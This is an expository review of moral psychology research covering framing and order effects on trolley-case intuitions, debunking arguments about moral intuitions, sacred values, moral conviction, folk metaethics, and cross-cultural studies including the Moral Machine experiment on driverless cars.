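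The correlation has several possible explanations. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice dog mess and body odor more because they see them as signs that someone has broken a rule, and so feel disgust more often. Conservatives also tend to be more easily disgusted and, in some circumstances, more punitive, so politics could account for part of the link. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, by Landy and Jared Piazza, casts doubt on a special connection between disgust and morality. In their four studies, sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments, and sensitivity to disgust predicted nonmoral evaluations, possibly because some people react strongly to everything.

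### Order and wording

The order of cases has a more dependable effect than disgust does. People who judge the footbridge case first usually condemn pushing the man, and they are then less willing to approve of throwing the switch than people who judge the switch case first. Order affects judgments of the footbridge case much less. One explanation is that people try to be consistent, so they hesitate to approve of sacrificing one person for five just after condemning it.

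Matthew Liao and colleagues found in 2012 that people's judgments of the loop case depend on whether they have just read the switch case or the footbridge case. Thomson had used her own verdict on the loop case as evidence against the view that using someone as a means explains the difference between the switch and footbridge cases. If the verdict depends on which case people read beforehand, it is poor evidence for or against that view.

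Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that an order effect need not be irrational, since people can learn something from the first case. The footbridge case might remind a reader that a sacrifice has a victim, which is a good reason to reconsider the switch case. But someone who reads both cases ends up with the same information in either order. If the order still affects the final verdicts on the two cases, either some people haven't taken full account of both cases or the order itself has influenced them.

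The best-known wording effect comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between a program that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. Others were told that 400 people would die under the first program, which describes the same outcome, and only 22 percent chose it. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. This may explain part of the effect, and it means that experimenters can't assume two wordings are equivalent just because the numbers add up.

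A 50-point gap is unusually large. In 2021 McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments in which researchers described the same moral choice by either its good or its bad outcomes. The average effect was a d of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. If opinion on a case is evenly divided, a d of 0.50 means that the wording shifts about 20 percent of verdicts from one side to the other, and a d of 0.22 means about 9 percent. In 2016 Joanna Demaree-Cotton had reached a similar estimate by applying a different method to studies of both wording and order. She calculated that, on average, about four in five intuitions would have been the same whichever wording or order people saw.

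These estimates have two opposing biases. A comparison between groups shows only the net shift, so it underestimates how many people a new wording affects if it turns some in favor of an act and others against it. But researchers usually pick cases on which people disagree, because those are easier to influence than judgments such as whether it is wrong to beat a child for fun. The share of everyday moral verdicts that depend on wording is therefore probably below one in five.

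People also change their answers even when the text stays the same. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and some ratings changed between sessions. Erik Helzer and colleagues found that individual differences are still fairly stable, so someone who gives more utilitarian answers than most people usually does so again. When researchers show one person both wordings of a case, some of the changes they see would have happened even if the person had read the same wording twice.

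### Whether philosophers do better

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases can answer experiments on untrained participants with the expertise defense. Just as a doctor sees more in an X-ray than a patient does, someone who has studied ethics for years may be able to judge a moral case without being distracted by how it is presented.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested order effects in 2012 with more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts at least as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means is not. Some of the philosophers seem to have chosen the principle to fit verdicts they had just given,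 which is surprising because specialists might be expected to judge the cases by the principle.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other academics trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were familiar with the problems, had stable opinions about them or specialized in them were no less susceptible to these effects.

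A defender of philosophical expertise can still argue that it lies in constructing and criticizing arguments, over months and with other people, rather than in giving verdicts during a survey. The experiments don't test that kind of expertise, but they are evidence against the claim that trained philosophers' intuitions about trolley cases are less affected by irrelevant influences than other people's.

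### The argument from framing

To debunk a belief is to argue that it loses its support because its cause is unrelated to its truth. Sinnott-Armstrong has used framing effects, which for him include the effects of both wording and order, to argue against moral intuitionism. Moral intuitionism is the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. His argument runs roughly as follows.

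1. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in many circumstances.
2. Intuitions that depend on framing are unreliable.
3. Someone who knows that intuitions are often unreliable needs a further reason before trusting a particular one.
4. So, for anyone who knows about these effects, no moral intuition is justified without further support.

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes only that intuition can't justify moral beliefs on its own. He doesn't claim that these beliefs are false or that nobody can justify them.

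Demaree-Cotton's estimate bears on the second and third premises. She argues that if four in five intuitions survive a change of framing, they are much more reliable than the argument assumes. McDonald's corrected figure would strengthen her case. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that a person rarely knows whether a particular intuition is one that a change of framing would alter, so it makes sense to check it before relying on it, as one would check a thermometer from a drawer where one in ten is broken.

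The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can recognize vulnerable cases. They often can, because presentation mostly changes judgments about hard and unfamiliar cases. An intuitionist could then trust the judgment that gratuitous cruelty is wrong and be cautious about the loop case. Sinnott-Armstrong would answer that sorting cases this way is itself a form of further support. If so, his conclusion may be correct but would change little in practice, because most people already have such support for their firmest moral beliefs.

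### Greene's and Singer's arguments

Greene has the more ambitious aim of showing that deontological intuitions deserve less trust than utilitarian ones. *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (Dale and Gawronski, 2022) sets out several versions of his argument. The philosopher Selim Berker reconstructed the first version in 2009, and Greene accepted the reconstruction.

1. The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to what makes a dilemma personal, such as close physical contact.
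2. Those features are morally irrelevant.
3. So these processes respond to morally irrelevant features.
4. So deontological intuitions carry no weight in deciding what is right.

Peter Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. Human ancestors lived in small groups in which all violence happened at close range, so people evolved a strong reaction against pushing someone to his death but not against throwing a switch. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only in the last two hundred years, and concludes that the difference in reaction is no guide to what is right. *Controlled and Automatic Processes in Moral Decision-Making* (Raia, 2025) discusses a similar explanation of why people feel obliged to save a child drowning in front of them but not a child starving far away. Early humans could not know about people in distant places or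 help them.

Berker's main objection is that the conclusion depends entirely on the second premise, which doesn't come from science. Anyone who already accepts that premise has a reason to discount the difference between the two trolley cases, whichever part of the brain produced it. In 2018, Peter Königs extended this criticism to Greene's later arguments and concluded that Greene had not shown how dual-process theory could advance moral theory.

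Berker's objection is much less damaging to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, because hardly anyone thinks that the order of two stories affects what is right. People disagree more about whether it matters how a person kills. Someone who believes in rights may think that using one's own body against another person is a distinctive kind of wrong.

If an evolutionary origin discredits an intuition, Singer's argument also undermines utilitarian premises, since evolution presumably explains why people think that suffering is bad and that more deaths are worse than fewer. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek replied that natural selection would not favor equal concern for strangers, so evolution can't explain that principle away. Their reply defends impartiality but not the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad, which a utilitarian also needs.

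Greene's argument also generalizes too quickly. Trolley cases reveal little about why people think they should keep promises or not steal from shops, and Dale and Gawronski note that the supposedly unreliable emotional processes probably don't produce those judgments. Even for trolley cases, the difference between the two verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong. Greene himself asks whether people are oversensitive to personal contact on the footbridge or undersensitive to its absence at the switch. At most, the difference shows that one of the verdicts is somewhat unreliable.

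The effect is large enough to support that limited conclusion. In Greene's footbridge experiments, replacing the push with a trapdoor changed roughly 30 verdicts in 100, far more than incidental disgust has changed in any large study. But four in ten people still condemned the trapdoor version. Personal force can't explain their judgment, so discounting its influence gives no reason to doubt them.

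To show that the deontological verdict is the faulty one, Greene offers a second argument.

1. People should trust controlled thinking more than automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared them for it.
2. Many important moral problems, such as climate change and global poverty, are unfamiliar in this sense.
3. Automatic emotional processes produce deontological judgments, and controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones.
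4. So people should trust their utilitarian judgments more when they face such problems.

This argument needs psychology, unlike Berker's version of the first argument, because its third premise is an empirical claim. Dale and Gawronski challenge that premise using research with the CNI model. Cognitive load and time pressure also do not consistently make utilitarian answers less common, which is further evidence against it. Raia questions the contrast between the two processes on different grounds, arguing, much as McHugh's group does, that an automatic reaction may result from earlier deliberation.

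Order effects create another problem for Greene. The footbridge verdict, which he wants to discount, stays much the same whichever case comes first. Approval of throwing the switch, which he counts as characteristically consequentialist, weakens when people see the footbridge case first. If sensitivity to irrelevant factors is a reason to distrust a judgment, order effects give more reason to distrust the consequentialist one. The experiments with philosophers suggest that careful thought does not make it more stable.

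## Sacred values, moral conviction and belief in objective morality

Changes in wording and order mostly affect judgments about hard or unfamiliar cases. Other moral views seem much firmer, and people say they would not give them up for anything. Psychologists have measured this firmness by asking whether people would trade a value for something else, whether they see an attitude as a matter of right and wrong, and whether they think someone who disagrees must be mistaken.

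### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca define a protected value as one that resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. For example, someone might say that no animal species should be allowed to die out under any circumstances. Baron and Spranca suggest that such values come from absolute rules about actions, not from concern about outcomes.

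People with a protected value often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. This is what we would expect if they follow a rule against the act of destroying a forest, whatever its size. Such a rule also applies to their own actions, and many think it would be wrong for them to buy shares in a logging company, even if someone else would otherwise buy the same shares at the same price. They also get angry at the idea of a trade-off, and tend to deny that one is ever necessary. Lim and Baron found these responses among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, although the three groups protected different things. Strength of feeling alone did not seem to explain the results.

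The theory also predicts that protected values will make people more reluctant to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing. *Protected values and omission bias*, by Ilana Ritov and Baron, reports this pattern in three experiments. For example, opening a dam for a month each year might save 20 species of fish but wipe out two others downstream. People who say that causing extinctions is never acceptable tend to tolerate fewer extinctions downstream, even though keeping the dam closed means losing more species.

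Protected values don't always take this form. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, the psychologists Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin found that people with such values preferred to act, and were more likely to feel obliged to do something than forbidden to do it. For example, someone who cares deeply about fish may see opening the dam as a duty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* describes research by Daniel Bartels and Medin in which people with protected values were sometimes sensitive to quantity.

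### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendentally important, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods. Making the comparison is itself a violation, because someone who works out how much money a friendship is worth has already stopped being a proper friend.

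Tetlock distinguishes three kinds of trade-off. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a cleaner. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

What people consider taboo varies with their politics. Tetlock's group asked students from American campus political groups about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and adoption rights for orphans. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. The Marxists were also more offended than the others by routine purchases.

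In the best-known experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and he must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. Robert either decides easily and quickly, or finds the decision very difficult and makes it only after much thought. The table shows participants' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7, based on ratings such as how immoral, unfair and disgusting the decision was.

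| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Participants were more than twice as outraged when Robert took a long time to decide to save Johnny instead of keeping the money as when he decided at once, although the boy lived either way. They were also more inclined to punish him. When he had to choose between two boys, they judged him more favorably if he took a long time. Tetlock's group had predicted both results. Their theory was that considering a taboo trade-off is itself an offense, while agonizing over a tragic one honors both values.

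The experiment doesn't fully isolate deliberation, because the Robert who decided slowly also found the choice hard. Participants may have condemned him for being tempted, which is evidence about his character, rather than for taking time to think. The taboo version is also ambiguous, because better equipment and more talented doctors could save other patients. A utilitarian might see the choice as one between lives and think that Robert should take his time.

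Participants who read the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, especially if Robert had deliberated. Tetlock's group calls this moral cleansing and suggests that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off makes people feel contaminated. But they acknowledge that the story may instead have had this effect by drawing attention to the shortage of donors.

### Whether people will trade after all

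Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how absolute such refusals are. They asked participants whether acts such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. In one experiment, participants had to think of benefits that might justify some of the acts. The share of protected values then fell from 48 to 34 percent for those acts and hardly changed for the others.

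Low probabilities had a larger effect. Participants imagined deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, cause a plant species to become extinct. Some said they would reject the wheat if it did any harm, or even if it did none. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these people approved it 43 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when the chance of harm was one in ten. Someone who considered a harm infinitely bad would reject any finite benefit that carried even a tiny risk of it, although these people may have treated one in ten million as zero. In another experiment, the amount of harm mattered about as much for protected values as for others, even though people claimed that quantity made no difference.

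Baron and Leshner may overstate how weakly people hold protected values when they call them "strong opinions, weakly held". In another of their experiments, people could choose from many ways of qualifying an answer, but in 38 percent of cases they said they couldn't imagine the act being acceptable. Most people who were asked to think of an exception either found none or kept their original answer.

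*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. An official who refuses to pay for Johnny's transplant "to save money" will cause outrage, but one who refuses "so that we can treat other children" may not. The new description could be a rhetorical trick, but it could also give people accurate information about what the money would do.

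Tanner and Medin found that framing affected people with few protected values but not people with strong ones. This seems to point the other way, but their experiment varied whether the same outcome was described as a gain or a loss, as in the disease problem. A person with a firm rule about an outcome can ignore that change and still respond to a description that changes which of her values seems to be at stake.

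In *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) argue that research has mostly used low stakes, and that people must become less deferential to sacred values as the stakes rise, because no society can afford unlimited spending on all of them. This seems right for public budgets, but people can resist for a long time before they have to accept such trade-offs.

### Money and peace offers

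Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, would justify a compromise. By this test, 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about the land, and more than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about their right to return to their former homes in Israel.

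The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for peace. The second version added a material benefit of $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

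People who opposed a compromise but were not absolutists became less hostile when the deal included a material benefit, such as money or, in some versions, a life free from the threat of violence. The same addition made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition.

A symbolic concession by the other side reduced the absolutists' opposition. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and cut the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three-quarters. It did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were probably not responding to a better chance of peace. Still, a settler might see a Palestinian promise to drop the right of return as practically useful as well as symbolic. To try to rule this out, the deals specified that Israel would not absorb any refugees.

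The researchers randomly assigned the deals but not the values, so absolutists may have differed from other participants in religion, trust or past losses, any of which could make a payment look like a bribe. However, the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that people who regarded Iran's nuclear program as sacred were less supportive of a deal in which the United States cut aid to Israel when the deal also included $40 billion for Iran. It also mentions similar results in Indonesia. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review from the same research program, still argues that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire.

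Material benefits can still help in peace talks. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians and found that both publics preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The popular deals tended to include practical changes, such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, but also recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation-state. The study's conclusions cover whole populations without separating out absolutists, whose opposition can matter out of proportion to their numbers because they are more willing to support violence.

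### Moral conviction

People can see an issue as moral and still accept some compromise on it. Linda Skitka uses the term moral conviction for an attitude that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong. She measures it by asking people directly. For example, participants rate how much their view of abortion reflects their core moral beliefs, from "not at all" to "very much". This lets each participant decide which issues are moral, whereas a researcher who picks them in advance may include some that participants regard as practical questions.

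Skitka distinguishes moral conviction from attitude strength, which psychologists measure by how extreme, important and certain an attitude is. A man who spends two hours a day in traffic may be completely certain that his city needs a new bridge and think it very important. If he sees the bridge as useful rather than as a moral cause, he has a strong attitude but little moral conviction.

In 2005 Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that moral conviction predicts intolerance even after controlling for attitude strength. People with more moral conviction about an issue were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a neighbor or friend, and sat farther from such a person in a waiting room. Groups whose members disagreed about a moralized issue were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it.

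Moral conviction also weakens deference to authority. Skitka, Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 on Oregon's law allowing physician-assisted suicide. People with strong moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less to decide it, while people with strong religious convictions trusted it more, so religion alone doesn't explain the effect. In another study, people with a strong moral conviction against torture were better at resisting a group that unanimously favored it.

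The same tendency has a benefit for democracies. Skitka and Bauman found that people with more moral conviction about presidential candidates were more likely to say they had voted in 2000 and to intend to vote in 2004. This held for the political left and right, and after accounting for how strongly people identified with a party. But people overreport voting, and those who want to seem principled may also exaggerate how much they vote.

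### How issues become moral

Moralization is the process by which a preference becomes a moral matter. Paul Rozin and two colleagues studied it in 1997 by comparing people who had given up meat for moral reasons with people who had done so for their health. The moral vegetarians were more disgusted by meat and gave more reasons for avoiding it. Many Americans had also come to regard smoking as a moral failing, and in 1999 Rozin and Leher Singh found that people who disapproved of it more strongly were also more disgusted by it. Such surveys can't show whether disgust makes people moralize meat and smoking or moralizing them produces the disgust.

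Gray's theory of dyadic morality suggests that an issue becomes moral when people start to see victims. A 2015 study by Mark Brandt, Daniel Wisneski and Skitka found evidence against this. They followed Americans through the 2012 presidential campaign and measured their feelings about the candidates, their beliefs about the harm and good each candidate would do, and their moral conviction. Changes in feelings both preceded and followed changes in moral conviction, but changes in beliefs about harm only followed them.

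An experiment by Wisneski and Skitka suggests that emotion strengthens moral conviction about an issue only when the emotion is about that issue. They showed participants photographs of aborted fetuses, other disgusting or harmful scenes, or neutral scenes. Only the abortion photographs increased moral conviction about abortion, and only when participants saw them for long enough to be aware of them. Disgust accounted for the increase better than anger or perceived harm did. This fits the finding that incidental disgust does not make moral judgments harsher.

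Reasons also seem to matter. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues tracked students through a university course that described the suffering of farm animals. Some came to see eating meat as a moral issue. The best predictors of this change were emotions such as guilt and disgust, and connecting meat to a moral principle the students already held. A student who believes cruelty is wrong can come to object to factory farming without adopting a new value, just by recognizing it as cruel.

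In three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans, Rabia Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues gave people arguments against hiring algorithms and crime-surveillance technology. Both moral arguments and practical ones, such as cost, turned people against the technology. But moral arguments also increased moral conviction and made people less willing to compromise, while practical ones reduced moral conviction. Opponents who argue that hiring algorithms are unjust may therefore win supporters who are less willing to accept partial reform.

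### Whether people think morality is objective

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and whether they can be objectively true. Objectivists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, while relativists hold that the truth of moral claims depends on the standards of a person or a culture. Psychologists who study folk metaethics investigate which view ordinary people hold.

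In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley had participants rate their agreement with statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and matters of taste. They then told participants that someone else disagreed, and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken or both could be right. Answering that one must be mistaken counted as treating the statement as objective. Participants treated ethical statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and much more objective than statements about conventions or tastes.

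The answers varied greatly by issue. Most people thought someone who approved of robbing a bank to pay for a vacation must be mistaken, but they were much less likely to say this of someone who disagreed with them about abortion or euthanasia. Goodwin and Darley later found that people treat a moral belief as more objective when they think most others share it, and that beliefs about bad acts seem more objective than beliefs about good ones. Agreement is weak evidence of objectivity, since a whole society can be wrong, but people may reasonably take it as a sign that the question has an answer.

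In their 2011 experiments, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues told participants about an act, such as a man stabbing a random passerby to test a new knife, and about two people who disagreed over whether it was wrong. When both people came from the participant's own culture, participants tended to agree that at least one of them must be mistaken. They agreed less when the person who thought the act was fine came from an isolated warrior society, and less still when that person was an extraterrestrial with completely different concerns. The researchers concluded that many people are relativists but give objectivist answers when they are thinking only of their own culture.

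A participant who says that neither side must be wrong isn't necessarily a relativist. She might doubt that an extraterrestrial means the same thing by "wrong", think that nobody can know who is right, or want to avoid calling a foreigner's customs mistaken. Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most participants don't interpret the questions as researchers intend. When they asked people to explain their answers, many talked about why people disagree or how hard it is to know the truth, instead of whether there is a truth to know.

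In a study published the same year, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to solve this problem by explaining the possible positions more carefully and checking whether participants had understood them. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and those of their culture. This contradicts the usual reading of Goodwin and Darley's results, but teaching people the distinctions may have led some to form a view they hadn't held before. Many people may well have no settled opinion about whether morality is objective until a researcher asks.

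### How far the three overlap

Refusal to trade is closely linked to moral conviction. Timothy Ryan reported in 2017 that people who hold an attitude with more moral conviction are more opposed to compromise on it, and more willing to punish politicians who compromise and to give up money for it. Kodapanakkal's experiments suggest that part of this link is causal, since strengthening people's moral conviction about an issue made them less willing to compromise. But many people who moralize an issue would still accept some trade. Even when two protected values conflicted, Baron and Leshner's participants usually said that sacrificing one of them wouldn't be immoral.

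Belief in objectivity has some of the same consequences as moral conviction. Goodwin and Darley found that people who regard a moral belief as objective are less open to those who disagree and more likely to think badly of their morals. Yet moral conviction doesn't seem to require objectivism. In a 2013 study by Wright and two colleagues, participants decided for themselves which issues were moral, and still said that both sides of a disagreement could be right on some of them. Some participants may have misread the question, as Bush and Moss would suspect.

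Abortion is the clearest case in which the measures diverge. Many people have strong moral convictions about it and some refuse any compromise, but Goodwin and Darley's participants treated it as one of the less objective issues. Goodwin and Darley's later finding about agreement may explain this. A woman who is certain that abortion is wrong also knows that millions of people disagree, so she may hesitate to say that the question has one correct answer but be just as determined to vote on it.

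## Moral judgment and fairness across societies

Goodwin and Darley studied American students, as psychologists often do. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) made the best-known case that relying on such samples is a mistake, in *The Weirdest People in the World?* They cited Jeffrey Arnett's survey of leading American psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68 percent of study participants came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries. Those countries had about 12 percent of the world's population.

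This matters because Henrich and colleagues, reviewing experiments from many societies, found that results often varied and that WEIRD people were frequently at one extreme. According to Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), the results that varied included those on visual perception, cooperation and the sense of fairness. One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, to which Plunkett and Greene compared the trolley cases. American students see it strongly, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly see it at all.

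Arnett and two colleagues repeated his survey for the years 2014 to 2018. The American share of participants had fallen to a little over 60 percent, but mainly because other English-speaking countries and Western Europe supplied more. Some large projects now reach much further. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) used nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries. Most international studies of moral dilemmas are less representative because they recruit students or people who happen to visit a website.

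### Trolley cases around the world

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They grouped the countries into the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters used by the Moral Machine project. Before collecting data, they committed to excluding anyone who failed an attention check, found the material confusing, took the survey in a second language or already knew dilemmas of this kind. These rules excluded 80.6 percent of the sample. The most common reason was familiarity with such dilemmas, which more than half of the participants already knew.

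Participants rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows the results for the participants who remained. The effect of personal force is the difference in ratings between pushing the man with a pole and dropping him through a trapdoor. The effect of intention is the difference in ratings between the trapdoor case and the ordinary switch case, in which the death is a side effect. The interaction is how much more personal force lowered the ratings when the death was a means than when it was a side effect.

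| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force (d) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Intention (d) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interaction (points on the scale) | about 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| People in the interaction analysis | 323 | 690 | 2,971 |

Personal force and intention both made the sacrifice less acceptable in every cluster. This was also true when the researchers included every participant, so the exclusions didn't cause the result.

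The interaction, which Greene had reported in 2009, was clear only in the Western cluster. The Southern estimate was nearly as large and the Eastern one was close to zero, but the researchers called both results inconclusive because they had planned for 1,800 people in each cluster and had far fewer in these two. When they included all participants, the Eastern cluster also showed strong evidence of an interaction in the trolley cases, but neither the Eastern nor the Southern cluster did in a parallel set of dilemmas about a speedboat. Eastern participants were also about twice as likely as Western ones to find the material confusing, perhaps because it was written for Americans.

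The researchers had expected both effects to be stronger in collectivistic cultures, which emphasize duties to the group, because people there report feeling guilt and shame more often. They found no strong association, but most of these results were also inconclusive, so the study doesn't rule out a modest influence of collectivism.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) compared how often people accept the sacrifice in the switch, loop and footbridge cases, using 70,000 responses from visitors to the Moral Machine website. In all 42 countries, people approved of the sacrifice most often in the switch case and least often in the footbridge case. Across countries, approval averaged 81 percent for the switch, 72 percent for the loop and 51 percent for the footbridge.

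The overall level of approval varied much more than the order. People in China and Japan approved less often than Americans, as earlier studies had found. But comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the most approving Western countries and China and Japan are among the least approving Eastern ones.

Approval of sacrificing one person to save others was higher in countries with more relational mobility, meaning that people can easily leave old relationships and form new ones. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case, and it remained after the researchers accounted for wealth, religiosity and individualism. The researchers suggest that people distrust those who endorse sacrificing someone, and that this distrust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. But the evidence for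 this distrust comes from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. The pattern also depends mostly on a handful of Asian countries.

The 51 percent for the footbridge case is far above what most laboratory studies find. The sample may be part of the reason, since about a third were young, college-educated men. The procedure may also have mattered, because every visitor judged all three cases, with cartoon illustrations. Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026), in *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, gave each case to a separate group of 88 Venezuelan students. Eighty-four percent would pull the lever and 18 percent would push the man. Half of each group had just read a passage denying free will, which made people less willing to pull the lever, so the 84 percent would probably have been higher without it. As in other studies, more people would pull the lever than push the man,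 but little can be learned about Venezuela by comparing these percentages with the website's.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine's main task was about driverless cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The user chooses which group the car should spare. The scenarios tested nine preferences:

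- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- the young or the elderly
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- people of higher or lower social status
- the fit or the less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Most scenarios varied several of these features at once. For example, users might have to choose between sparing elderly women crossing legally and sparing young men in the car. From millions of decisions, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered on average across the combinations it appeared in. They measured this as the probability of sparing characters with the feature minus the probability of sparing characters without it. For age the difference was 0.49, so users spared the young roughly three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young.

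The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women.

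These comparisons can make the differences look larger than they are, because the researchers standardized each country's scores. A standardized score shows how far a country is from the average country, relative to the usual spread between countries. If every country strongly preferred to spare the young, the one with the mildest preference would still have a very low standardized score. In the unstandardized data, most countries had the same preferences in different strengths, and nearly all preferred to spare women. Individuals also differed mostly in the strength of their preferences. Among the 492,921 users who gave personal details, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and nonreligious people all leaned the same way on each of the nine comparisons.

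The differences in strength followed social patterns. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more. Countries that differed more from the United States culturally also differed more from it in their preferences (a correlation of 0.49). The researchers take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample, which is reasonable because random clicking would not produce them. But the patterns don't show that a country's users represent its population. People with internet access and an interest in driverless cars could differ from the rest of their country and still vary between countries in the same way as the populations do.

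The method has a more serious problem that a larger or better sample would not solve. Users had to choose one group or the other, so nobody could say that the car should ignore age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions about how to program such cars. Those who had to choose gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users, and 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. But when others could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Most people still wanted it to save the larger group.

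In a reply published with the critique, the Moral Machine's researchers pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option didn't. They wrote that it would be just as accurate to offer a car that kills children and the elderly indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study, their equality option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. More than 84 percent still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

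The reply also reported new data from 585,531 users who, after the main task, had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favored humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding. Their earlier choices had favored high-status characters, but on the sliders they tended to treat status as irrelevant. The sliders started near each user's estimated preference, which may have discouraged people from moving them all the way to the middle.

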